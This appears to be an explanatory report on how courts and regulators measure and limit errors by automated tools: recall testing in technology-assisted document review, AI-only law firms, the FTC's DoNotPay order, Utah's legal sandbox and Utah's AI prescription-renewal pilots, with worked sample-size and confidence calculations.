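| Never read | 940,000 | 8 of 2,000 | 3,760 |

Estimated recall is 15,840 out of 20,440, or 77.5%. Each relevant document in the unread sample stands for 470 others. Finding 12 instead of 8 would therefore lower the estimate to 71%, and finding 4 would raise it to 85%.

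According to the order, an estimate of about 70% to 80% is "consistent with" an adequate review, but a review can pass with a lower figure or fail with a higher one. This caution makes sense because a few documents can change the estimate considerably. If the samples show that many important, non-duplicate documents remain, the party must continue its review and may have to repeat the test. A court-appointed special master settles disagreements, and the parties can ask the court to review the decision. The Eastern District of Virginia's *Validation Protocol Order* (2020), from an antitrust case brought by peanut farmers, begins with very similar wording.

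Parties can also negotiate a stopping rule. The Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 9* (2024), in litigation over sexual assaults on Uber passengers, lets Uber pause its review once 10% or fewer of at least 1,000 consecutive top-ranked documents are relevant. At that point, finding one more relevant document means reading at least ten, which would cost $50 or more at MSL's figure of $5 per document. The rule therefore sets an implicit price for a relevant document but doesn't guarantee any level of recall. Uber must then disclose its estimated recall and the numbers used to calculate it. The plaintiffs also wanted the parties to discuss further work if the estimate was below 80%. Uber called that threshold unreasonable and unlikely to be achievable with any TAR method.

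In a separate case, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked the court in 2026 to raise the recall target in Uber's TAR protocol from 75% to 85%. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson refused because Uber had only 11 days left to finish its production, according to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026). The ruling therefore does not establish that 75% was enough.

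### How good were human reviewers?

Courts accepted TAR partly because the alternatives performed badly. Peck cites a 1985 experiment by David Blair and M. E. Maron in which experienced searchers looked through 40,000 documents about a train accident. The searchers were supposed to find at least 75% of the relevant documents for each of 51 requests, and thought they had, but on average they found 20%.

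In 2010, Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot reported that two computer systems matched an original human review at least as well as two new teams of human reviewers did. The next year, Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack concluded from a public research competition that technology-assisted review (TAR) could be more accurate than having people read every document, even though people using TAR read only 1.9% of the documents on average. For the topics they studied, 0.3% to 1.5% of about 569,000 emails were relevant.

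Roitblat and colleagues treated the original human review as correct, so they measured agreement instead of accuracy. They put agreement among reviewers at 70% to 75%, but most documents were easy to reject. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) gives a stricter figure for the same study. Of the documents that either the original reviewers or a new team marked relevant, both marked only about 16%.

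Experts may classify the same records differently on a second review. Cormack and Grossman cite a state archivist whose two classifications of the same records overlapped by 60% to 81%, depending on the category. If the archivist chose the same number of records each time, the second review would have a recall of about 75% to 89% measured against the first. A recall target of 95% would therefore require software to match an expert's decisions more closely than this archivist matched their own.

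### Language models as reviewers

A language model doesn't need labelled examples. Lawyers write a prompt that describes what is relevant, much like the instructions they give junior reviewers, and the model applies it to each document. *Beyond the Bar* describes itself as the first study of this approach in a live legal matter, using GPT-4.

In June 2026, Robert Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave tested a newer product, Relativity's aiR, on 45,004 documents from the opioid litigation. Cameron recounts in *Gen AI TAR* that they compared it with an older Relativity tool that ranked documents for a 24-person team. An expert coded a random sample of 1,000 documents as the reference standard.

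| | Recall (95% interval) | Precision (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| aiR | 87.7% (77.9–94.2%) | 28.6% (22.8–35.0%) |
| Older tool with human reviewers | 64.4% (52.3–75.3%) | 39.2% (30.4–48.4%) |

The expert found 73 relevant documents in the sample, so these recall figures amount to 64 and 47 documents. Cormack and Grossman object that people had the final say in only one of the two reviews. The human reviewers rejected 34% of the documents the expert considered relevant, so no ranking tool could have achieved more than about 66% recall with them. When Cormack and Grossman applied the same human decisions to aiR's choices, aiR's recall fell to 59.5%, below the older tool's 64%.

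Cormack and Grossman also compared the tools without the human decisions, and the older one again had higher recall, at 97.2% against 88% for aiR. This second comparison is less convincing because the older tool selected 34,409 documents, or 76% of the collection, while aiR's figures imply that it selected about 22%. Cormack and Grossman acknowledge that using the older tool this way would probably cost too much. They also have a stake in the argument because they developed a rival method, which they report performed about as well as aiR after training on 2,000 documents. Still, much of the original gap clearly came from disagreement between the reviewers and the expert.

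The study reached 88% only by also counting documents that aiR labelled "marginal" or "error" as relevant. If "error" means the tool could not process a document, treating these documents as relevant is the same choice as counting an unreadable retinal photograph as a referral. It raises recall, but somebody has to deal with the extra documents.

According to Cormack and Grossman, aiR offered only two workable cut-offs in this study, one with the marginal documents and one without. Lawyers using a ranked list can raise recall from 75% to 85% by reading further down, but with aiR they might have to rewrite the prompt and test it again. The study covers a single, heavily publicized dispute, and Redgrave has kept its prompts confidential, so the results may not apply to an ordinary case.

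### Two court orders, one week apart

In Schulte v. LinkedIn, an antitrust case, LinkedIn used 25 keyword searches to select 204,444 documents and let Relativity aiR make the final relevance decisions. People checked samples from each category. The plaintiffs asked for the elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of human reviewers. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request on June 30, 2026, because the plaintiffs had not identified a "specific deficiency" in LinkedIn's production, according to eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026). LinkedIn had already disclosed that it was using TAR, as an earlier order required.

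DLA Piper (2026), where Peck now works, calls Schulte the first federal ruling to accept generative AI for final decisions on relevance. But the plaintiffs never challenged that use, so Beeler did not have to decide how accurate the model must be. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out that the order does not bind other courts.

A week later, another judge in the same district approved a much more open arrangement in James v. Cerebras. The parties had agreed to disclose their prompts and to report any later change within three business days. They also had to identify documents the AI could not handle, such as images or poor scans, and explain how they would review them. *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (eDiscovery Today, 2026) reports that the protocol caps the elusion rate at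 3% and requires a sample of excluded documents large enough for 95% confidence with a two-point margin of error, or about 2,400 documents for a large collection.

The court order sets a numerical cap on the elusion rate, but the cap may not guarantee much. At 2% prevalence, an AI that rejected every document would have an elusion rate of 2% and meet the cap. The cap is more useful at 10% prevalence. If the AI discarded 850,000 of a million documents and 3% of those were relevant, it would miss 25,500 of the 100,000 relevant documents and have a recall of about 75%. The parties could fix the problem by adding a minimum recall or setting the cap as a fraction of prevalence.

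Courts have not yet consistently demanded stricter tests for language models. The sample in Cerebras is about the same size as the one in Da Silva Moore 14 years earlier, and Beeler applied the existing TAR rules. The newer dispute is about prompts. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) advises lawyers to treat prompts as confidential work product. Favro reports in *Court Issues Production Order for AI Search Prompts* that a Connecticut federal court has ordered a party to produce AI search prompts, but only in the context of expert evidence.

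### Who may see the sample?

A recall estimate depends on who decides what is relevant. If a company's lawyers define relevance too narrowly, they can wrongly reject documents during both training and the final test, and the estimate will still look good. The other side can discover this only by seeing some of the rejected documents.

Producing parties object that the rules entitle an opponent only to relevant documents. The Biomet court agreed and refused to order the company to hand over its full training set. Companies also argue that their choices of training documents reveal their lawyers' thinking. Other courts have required evidence of a problem before ordering disclosure, as Beeler did, partly to avoid a second lawsuit about how each side searched its files. But the requesting party may need to see the sample to find that evidence.

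Courts have ordered parties to disclose rejected documents when something looked wrong with the review. In Winfield v. City of New York (2017), the plaintiffs had examples of apparent coding mistakes, and the court ordered the city to give them a sample of rejected training documents. In litigation over the blood-pressure drug valsartan, a company failed to disclose its use of TAR in time, and the court let the plaintiffs examine 5,000 documents that the software had rejected.

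The Broiler Chicken protocol is a compromise that doesn't require suspicion of a faulty review. The other side receives the coding of all 3,000 documents and copies of any relevant, non-privileged ones that the review had missed. It doesn't see the documents that the reviewing lawyer again called irrelevant, so it can't check that lawyer's definition of relevance. To make that check possible in the passenger litigation, the plaintiffs proposed to code the non-privileged documents in the sample themselves, without knowing Uber's decisions. Uber objected that this would give them too much say in its search. In June 2025, however, the same court let Uber audit decisions the plaintiffs' lawyers had made about social media posts, according to JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases*.

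Hixson ordered a similar check in the FTC's case. Uber's reviewers had marked only about 10% of documents as relevant. Uber attributed the low rate to broad search terms, while the FTC attributed it to a narrow definition of relevance. Hixson ordered Uber to produce 300 randomly chosen documents that its reviewers had rejected during the first stage of training. Uber argued that these were work product, but Hixson replied that the same reasoning would protect the relevant documents too, so no review would ever produce anything.

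A sample of 300 is small, but it is enough to answer the question. If the FTC found no mistakes, then by the rule of three, fewer than 1% of the rejected documents would have been rejected wrongly, and the reviewers would have missed at most about 8% of the relevant documents. If it found 15 mistakes, the reviewers would have missed about 31%, and Uber's 75% recall would be closer to 52% by the FTC's definition of relevance.

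## AI that gives legal help to the public

When companies sue each other, each side's lawyers look for mistakes in the other's document review. Someone who uses software to collect an unpaid bill or apply for a visa usually has nobody to check the software's work, and may not be able to tell good legal help from bad. Regulators have mainly responded by restricting what the software may do or what its makers may claim, and by holding people or companies responsible for the results. Of the three regulators discussed here, only Utah's Supreme Court has called for numerical limits on harm.

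### Garfield.Law and the ban on case law

Garfield.Law uses software to chase unpaid invoices of up to £10,000 for businesses, taking the debtor to the small claims court if necessary. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised it in May 2025. The SRA called Garfield the first purely AI-based firm it had authorised to provide regulated legal services.

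Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes how Garfield works. The client uploads the unpaid invoice and any contract. Garfield checks for problems, such as a claim that is too old or an insolvent debtor, and drafts a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50. If the debtor still doesn't pay, Garfield can prepare a court claim, apply for a default judgment, respond to a defence and assemble the papers for trial.

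The SRA's announcement describes three main safeguards. Garfield can't propose relevant case law, which the regulator considers a high-risk area for language models. It takes each step only with the client's approval. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must have insurance. The announcement gives no maximum error rate.

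Client approval is probably the weakest of these safeguards. A builder can confirm the date and amount of an invoice but usually can't judge whether a court document makes the right legal argument.

The ban on case law requires Garfield to abstain on every question of case law, however easy, so its coverage of that task is zero. By comparison, IDx-DR abstains when a photograph is poor, and ChestLink abstains when its confidence that an X-ray is normal is too low. The ban doesn't rely on a confidence score, which could be wrong, and it is easy to check, because a single case citation in Garfield's output would show that it had failed.

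Because of the ban, the software cannot help clients find earlier court decisions that their claims depend on. This probably matters little for most unpaid invoices, where the dispute is usually about what the two sides agreed and did. It would matter more in areas of law that depend heavily on precedent. The ban also does not prevent other errors, such as claiming the wrong amount or leaving out an important fact.

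### Checking every document or a sample

At launch, Philip Young, the solicitor who founded Garfield, told Legal Futures that he was checking every document and would move to "risk-based sampling" once he was confident in the results. In its announcement, the SRA mentioned closer oversight during the launch phase, but it did not mention sampling or say what Garfield must achieve before the checks can be relaxed.

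Garfield still seems to rely on a lawyer checking every document. In 2025, a court ruling, Mazur, restricted the litigation work that unauthorised staff could do. Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur* reported Young's argument that Garfield was unaffected because software is not a legal person and a solicitor checked each document anyway. In April 2026, *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026) reported that a lawyer was still checking the documents that Garfield created with language models.

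Young has said that defended claims take the most time to check and make up about 2% to 5% of cases. Suppose Garfield handled 1,000 cases, 50 of them defended. A solicitor who checked all 50 and a random tenth of the other 950 would review 145 cases. If the 95 sampled cases contained no serious errors, the rule of three would put the true rate among undefended cases below about 3%, so there could still be about 30 serious errors among the 950.

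Undefended cases also lack an opponent who reads the claim critically. If the debtor never responds, the court may enter a default judgment. If Garfield had claimed too much, the debtor would owe the excess, and the client would have little reason to complain.

Young told Thomas that lawyers rarely need to change Garfield's work and that "the human-in-the-loop might be more a risk factor than a benefit". His argument relies on how often lawyers agree with the software, which "rarely" doesn't quantify. Few corrections could mean that the software is accurate or that the reviewer has stopped reading closely. Garfield could find out which by adding documents with known errors to the solicitor's queue and counting how many the solicitor catches.

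The results published so far show that people use Garfield and that it can succeed, but they don't include how many claims failed or how many documents needed correction. In June 2026, Garfield reported its first trial win, a £7,000 claim by a freelance consultant. The software prepared the case, including four witness statements, and a human barrister argued it in court. By then, users had started more than 600 claims, and Garfield had recovered or resolved over £500,000, according to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*.

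The SRA has since authorised a second firm of this kind, LawFairy, which handles immigration cases. Rose (2026), in *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm*, reports that LawFairy completed its first consumer case, helping a Swiss national get a UK visa. The firm applies fixed rules to cases that depend on objective criteria. It flags cases for human input when they require judgement, for example about whether an applicant is credible.

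Sönke Lund, a lawyer who chairs an International Bar Association working group on AI, warned in Thomas's article that such a system may fail to recognise that an exception applies. Escalation works only if the software can identify cases it shouldn't decide. If its rules leave out an exception, it may treat an unusual case as routine and give a confident wrong answer.

Other new firms keep lawyers more involved. Conclusive Legal, which launched in November 2026 offering fixed-price litigation, describes itself as AI-powered but "human first", according to Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026).

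### DoNotPay and the evidence for a "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay sold an online subscription that it promoted as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024, the FTC, which enforces US consumer protection law, announced a complaint against the company. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had presented its service as an adequate substitute for a human lawyer without testing whether its documents and advice were as good as a lawyer's. The company had also not hired or retained lawyers to check the quality of its legal features.

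The FTC also alleged that DoNotPay claimed it could save a customer hundreds of thousands of dollars in legal fees, and that it advertised features that were not available to people with its general membership.

The FTC's case against DoNotPay was about advertising, so the agency did not need to establish how often the service was wrong. The agency's *Decision and Order*, issued on January 14, 2025, requires DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order binds it for at least 20 years.

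DoNotPay may no longer claim that its service works like a human lawyer or another professional, such as an accountant, unless it already has "competent and reliable evidence" that the claim is true. The order accepts tests, studies and other evidence based on the expertise of professionals in the field. Qualified people must conduct and evaluate the work objectively, using methods that the profession generally accepts as accurate. For five years after it last makes a claim, the company must also keep any evidence that contradicts the claim.

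The order sets no sample size or pass mark. Suppose lawyers make a serious mistake in 5% of demand letters, and a company wants to show that its software's rate is at most five percentage points higher. If the software's true rate is also 5%, a study would need about 300 letters from each to have an 80% chance of showing this at the usual confidence level. Independent lawyers would have to grade all 600 letters without knowing whether a lawyer or the software wrote each one. They would also need a grading method that the profession accepts, and finding one may be harder than collecting the letters.

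DoNotPay can avoid all this by changing its advertisements. In replies to public comments, the FTC said the order adequately addressed the company's claims about its AI "without specifically mandating testing and auditing". The order therefore limits what DoNotPay may say about its service's accuracy but doesn't require the service to be accurate.

### Utah's legal sandbox

Utah has tried to regulate legal services by measuring harm. In August 2020, its Supreme Court created a "sandbox", a supervised pilot in which companies can offer legal services that the ordinary rules would prohibit, including services from nonlawyers and software. The court hoped that innovation and market forces would allow more people to get legal help. The pilot ends in 2027.

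The sandbox sorts services by how much a lawyer is involved. The researchers evaluating it, at the Institute for the Advancement of the American Legal System (IAALS), describe three levels:

| Level | Who provides the service | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Lawyers, in businesses that may have other owners or share fees | Data reports every three months |
| Moderate | Software or a nonlawyer, with a Utah lawyer overseeing development and quality | Monthly reports, and an audit if the court requires one |
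| High | Software or a nonlawyer, with little or no continuing involvement by a lawyer | Assessment by two lawyers before launch, monthly reports, and an audit after 20 to 30 completed cases |

Utah originally called these "risk" levels but changed the word to "innovation" because it sounded less negative. The court also wants risk judged against the help people can already get. In an early authorisation, for the company 1LAW, the Utah Supreme Court (2020) used such a comparison to rate the risk as moderate.

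One of the court's founding principles is that regulation should "establish probabilistic thresholds for acceptable levels of harm". However, the enforcement criteria that IAALS describes define levels of harm in words rather than numbers. A provider goes on a watch list for "minor" evidence of harm, and "ongoing" or "severe" problems can lead to suspension or termination. The criteria are more exact about reporting. For example, a provider that is 15 or more days late with its data qualifies for suspension.

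Utah counts three kinds of harm in the sandbox. A client may get an inaccurate or inappropriate legal result, fail to exercise a legal right because of ignorance or bad advice, or buy a service that is unnecessary or inappropriate. The 2019 proposal on which Utah based the sandbox also included paying too much and never seeking legal help, but Utah left those out.

### Nine complaints of harm in 76,216 services

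*An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) reports that sandbox providers had delivered 76,216 services by January 2024 and that the regulator had received 14 complaints, nine of which involved one of the three harms. That is one harm complaint per 8,468 services, or about 0.012%. The paper also reports one complaint of any kind per 4,011 services, but 14 complaints would be one per 5,444, and one per 4,011 would require 19 complaints.

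Complaints are rare whichever figure is right, but this doesn't show that harm is rare. If 1% of the services had harmed the client, there would have been about 760 cases of harm, and nine complaints would mean that about one harmed client in 85 had complained. That is plausible, because someone whose will contains a mistake may never learn of it, and someone who loses a case may blame the judge.

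Most of the services also provide little evidence about software working alone. Lawyers, their employees, or form-filling software with a lawyer involved delivered 60,284 of them, about 79%. The court had authorised only one provider at the highest level, and that provider withdrew before launching. The complaint rate therefore includes no services from software that worked with little or no lawyer involvement.

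Audits could find harm that clients miss, but Utah had completed only three by January 2024. Cornett and colleagues report that the audits found no "material or substantial harm" and that the services were at least satisfactory. If each audit covered 20 cases, as the procedure specifies, finding no such harm in any of the 60 would still be consistent with a harm rate of up to 5%, by the rule of three at 95% confidence. The true rate could be even higher, because the provider gathers the files for its own audit, and they may not be a random sample.

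Eisenberg, a trial lawyer who represents consumers, complained that the regulator hadn't released information about the audit process. By his account, the regulator had completed three audits by August 2022, when providers had delivered just over 27,000 services. The number of services nearly tripled over the next 17 months, but the number of completed audits apparently stayed at three.

Supporters of the sandbox have compared its providers with ordinary lawyers. A study covered in LawNext's *Comprehensive study of regulatory reform finds it is driving substantial innovation* (2022) found that authorised providers in Utah and Arizona did not attract substantially more complaints than lawyers. But Cornett and colleagues note that nobody systematically tracks equivalent data on the quality of traditional legal services. Lawyers' clients also can't complain about errors they don't notice, so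 lawyers and authorised providers could have similar complaint rates but different error rates.

### Fabricated citations

Language models sometimes invent court cases, and lawyers have cited them in court filings. English courts treat each false citation as a possible breach of the lawyer's duty to the court, however accurate the software usually is. The SRA's warning notice *Misuse of AI* (August 2026) tells solicitors to be sure that every case they cite is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation and supports their argument.

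The notice creates no new rule but explains how binding professional duties apply to AI, and solicitors who ignore it risk disciplinary action. It sets no error rate or method of checking. The SRA's rules do require each firm to have regulated work supervised by someone who has practised as a lawyer for at least three years.

In the leading case, Ayinde v Haringey (2025), the solicitor and barrister faced an application to make them pay wasted legal costs, and the court referred both to their regulators. The court said that a referral is likely to be appropriate whenever a lawyer puts false citations before a court. Relying on AI is no defence, and filing false material may also be contempt of court. In a 2026 case, the court found that an unregistered barrister had unintentionally misled it with AI-generated material. Another ruling, Munir, warned that failing to supervise the use of AI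 properly is also likely to lead to a referral, according to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm*.

False authorities can also harm clients. The law firm CMS describes an English case in which one damaged the claimant's credibility and contributed to higher costs and a civil restraint order, which limits a person's ability to bring further claims.

The SRA received 42 reports of potential AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *SRA issues warning notice on use of AI* (2026). These reports can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many documents solicitors prepared with AI. They also include problems other than errors, such as breaches of confidentiality.

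A rule against any false citation is much stricter than it may seem. If a tool invents a fixed share of its citations and the errors are independent, the chance that a document with 20 citations contains at least one false one is:

| Share of citations invented | Documents with at least one false citation |
|---|---|
| 5% | 64% |
| 1% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

Even a tool that gets 99.9% of citations right would produce a false citation in one document in 50. But the rule applies to the document the lawyer files, so a lawyer may use an unreliable tool and correct its output. If 1% of the tool's citations are false and the lawyer catches 95% of those, the share of filed documents with a false citation falls from 18% to about 1%.

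The rule is workable because anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a case exists. Checking whether the case supports the argument takes longer, because the lawyer has to read it. A tool that cites only real cases could still describe them wrongly. Courts and opponents are more likely to miss that kind of error, so a count of fabricated citations would understate how often legal AI is wrong.

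### Is imperfect help better than none?

The argument for tolerating some errors is that many people can't afford a lawyer. The freelance consultant in Garfield's first trial couldn't, and Young says her case would not have existed without the software. Utah's *Office of Legal Services Innovation Update* (2022) reports that 17 of the state's 29 counties have less than one lawyer per 1,000 residents. Providers in the state's sandbox, which can waive the rules on who may practise law, had reached 15 of those counties. The study that LawNext covered found that the only providers mainly serving people on low incomes were non-profits in Utah's sandbox.

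In Chow's rule, the harm assigned to an abstention should be high when no lawyer is available to take the case. A regulator that bans software with a 5% error rate may leave people to handle their cases alone and make more mistakes. Utah's list of harms doesn't capture this well, because it includes a deadline missed because of bad advice but not one missed because the person never sought help.

The opposing argument is that clients can't judge what they are buying. A Channel 4 documentary gave Garfield and a trainee solicitor the same task, preparing a claim for a builder owed £4,500. The trainee took four hours and would have cost £1,080, while Garfield took less than ten minutes and cost £120. The builder preferred Garfield because of the price. Legal Futures reported that the trainee's supervisor, who did not know who had prepared which papers, chose the trainee's because they included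 more information, and said that a judge would have to ask "quite a few questions" about Garfield's. The supervisor noticed gaps that the builder didn't mention, although a single case can't establish which is better and the supervisor may have recognised the trainee's style.

The builder's choice may still have been sensible. The trainee cost £960 more, about 21% of the debt, so paying for the trainee would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of recovering the money by more than 21 percentage points. This ignores any legal costs the builder could recover and the risk of having to pay the other side's. For a £10,000 debt, the increase would need to be only about ten points. The calculation would be very different for a visa application or an eviction, where the harm from a mistake could far outweigh the fee.

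Cheap services don't necessarily reach the people with the greatest need. Of the law firms using Garfield, an AI law firm, 60% wanted to recover their own debts, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers using AI law firm to recover their debts*.

The two arguments are compatible if someone other than the client checks the work. Utah asks clients how likely they are to recommend a service, which measures satisfaction but can't reveal errors they haven't noticed. Its audits are better suited to finding those errors, and they cost about $100 per file ($2,000 for 20). At that price, auditing 300 randomly chosen files would cost $30,000, or about 39 cents for each of the 76,216 services. If the auditors found no harmful errors, the overall rate of such errors would probably be below 1%, though a provider that handled only a few of those files could still have a much higher rate.

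## Utah's pilots of AI that prescribes medicine

In January 2026, the company Doctronic began using a system of language-model agents in Utah to handle requests to renew existing prescriptions. In October, the state approved another company's AI to write new prescriptions for acne. During these pilots, the state gives the AI more authority in stages. Doctors first check every decision before the patient gets the medicine, then check decisions afterwards, and finally check only a sample.

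### A waiver instead of a licence

State and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah gets around its own laws with a "regulatory mitigation agreement". The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can sign these agreements, which adjust how a rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The programme is separate from Utah's sandbox for legal services.

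Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets the terms for Doctronic. It was signed on October 23 and 24, 2025, though the heading still includes the word "draft". The state's licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI authorizes a prescription renewal. The division makes a similar promise to doctors whose only role is to be the named prescriber.

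The waiver covers nothing else, so Doctronic must obey all other state and federal laws, and patients who suffer harm can still sue. If the company breaks its obligations, the Office can demand a plan to fix the problem and void the agreement if the plan is inadequate. The Office can also end the agreement at any time for any reason. No particular error rate triggers either step. The agreement lasts 12 months from signature, and the Office may extend it once, by up to 12 months.

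### What the software may renew

A patient who wants a renewal first proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle of their current medicine. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national prescription network. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests due. If it finds the renewal appropriate, it can authorize a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply.

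The AI may renew only the drugs on an approved list of about 190, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. It can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. After a limited number of renewals, patients must see a clinician in person or by video.

The software must escalate a case to a doctor licensed in Utah if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule. It must also escalate when information conflicts, when a case falls outside clinical guidelines, or when the patient may have a complication from the medicine. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor too. The agreement refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" for complexity without giving them, so Doctronic seems to control the most important cut-off. An auditor could easily check whether the software caught a changed dose, but without those thresholds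 it would be harder to check whether it escalated every complex case.

When the software abstains because it can't match the patient's name or read the prescription, it gives the patient an email address for technical support instead of referring them to a doctor. These patients are probably missing from the published results, because renewals and escalations add up to 100% of the reported cases.

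### Three phases and no pass mark

The agreement sets out these phases:

| Phase | Patients | Review by doctors | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | Approval rate, concordance, technical completion |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the fact | The same, plus escalations that patients or pharmacists request |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

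Some press accounts differ from the agreement. Medical Economics (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class, but the agreement refers to patients, not drug classes. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10% sample, but the agreement requires doctors to review every decision in that phase. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, which summarizes a commentary by the health law professor Michelle Mello, gives the same figures as the agreement, 250 patients and then 1,000.

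The difference matters most for the riskier drugs. The approved list has about nine classes of drugs, so a rule of 250 decisions per class would require about 2,250 reviews for all nine classes to complete the first phase. Under the agreement's wording, 250 patients are enough for the whole list. If one patient in 50 takes a blood thinner, that group would include about five such patients, far too few to show whether the software handles blood thinners safely.

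The agreement calls its measures "benchmarks" but sets no minimum for any of them. A high approval rate could mean that most requests are routine or that the software misses problems, so it isn't clear whether a higher rate is better. The AI is supposed to maintain "clinical equivalency" with ordinary care, measured against doctors' usual decisions, but the agreement doesn't specify how close the match must be.

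It also doesn't name anyone to decide when Doctronic may move to the next phase. Read literally, it starts the second phase with patient 251, whatever happened to the first 250. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) has since described a stricter rule, under which Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before the second phase begins. It adds that the Office can change or cancel the pilot if it doesn't meet safety benchmarks. In practice, then, the Office decides when the second phase begins, using a standard it hasn't quantified.

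Utah did set minimum agreement rates for Legion, a company whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the AI's decisions must match doctors' on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which doctors review before the prescription is issued, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Legion's triggers for escalation are also more specific and include signs of suicidality or mania, severe side effects and pregnancy.

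Agreement on more than 98% of 250 prescriptions allows at most four disagreements, the same limit as in the green zone for banks' trading models. An AI that doctors would agree with only 98% of the time in the long run has a 44% chance of passing this test. The second test allows nine disagreements in 1,000. The same AI would pass it less than 1% of the time, but by the time it failed, up to 1,000 prescriptions would already have gone out.

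### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Doctors judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

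These percentages have different denominators. Converted to 1,000 requests, they give:

| Software's decision | Doctors' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| Escalate | Appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | Overly cautious | 87 |

The first doctor therefore disagreed with the software on about 15% of all requests, questioning a renewal in about 6.5% and finding an escalation unnecessary in 8.7%.

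The 97% figure is biased in the software's favor because the second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If the second doctor had read all 720 renewals and also questioned 9% of them, that would have been 65. Both doctors questioned 22, so the second would have questioned another 43 that the first had accepted. At least one doctor would then have questioned 108 renewals, or 15%. Agreement with the software is thus 97% if either doctor's approval is enough, 91% with a single doctor, and 85% on this assumption if both must approve.

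Doctronic would have failed Legion's 98% test by either published figure, though that may reflect the test as much as the software. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that the reviewing doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. If so, another doctor in the software's place would have failed too. A pass mark for agreement with doctors has to account for how often doctors agree with each other on the same kind of case, or count only disagreements that could harm the patient.

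Press accounts of the results give percentages without the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. Doctronic's agreement with the state suggests an upper limit on its size. Doctronic was still in the first phase when the state published the results, so if that phase ends at 250 patients, the results cover at most 250 patients, although some made several requests. With 250 requests, 180 would be recommended renewals, and the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 86% to 94% for the 91% agreement rate and from about 22% to 43% for the share of escalations that were overly cautious.

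A small sample matters even more for serious errors. About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had analysed the cases where its doctors disagreed with the software and rated them from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". But by the rule of three, 250 cases without a serious error are compatible with a true rate of up to 1.2%. If only the 180 renewals count, because a doctor decides the escalated cases anyway, the limit is about 1.7%. At a rate of 1.2%, a service that renewed 100,000 prescriptions would make 1,200 serious errors. Completing the second phase without a serious error would lower the limit to 0.24%, or 240 serious errors per 100,000 renewals.

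### How cautious should it be?

In its data sheet, the state calls the software's overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. The state says that less caution would eventually improve access to care, but that it isn't in a hurry. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests.

Tuning the software to escalate fewer cases risks missing some that need a doctor. Doctors considered about two escalations appropriate for every one they considered overly cautious. If the software can't tell the two groups apart, it will miss about two cases that a doctor should have seen for each needless escalation it avoids.

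By Chow's reasoning, the right amount of caution also depends on how much an escalation harms the patient. Doctronic cites estimates that patients who don't take their medicine as prescribed cost the US health system $100 billion to $300 billion a year, and its co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year to the problem. If an escalated patient gave up and stopped taking a blood-pressure drug, the abstention could do more harm than many imperfect renewals. But Medical Economics reports that patients whose requests the AI doesn't clear can have a free video visit with a doctor. If the visit happens quickly, an escalation does little harm, and the state is right to prefer too many escalations over too few.

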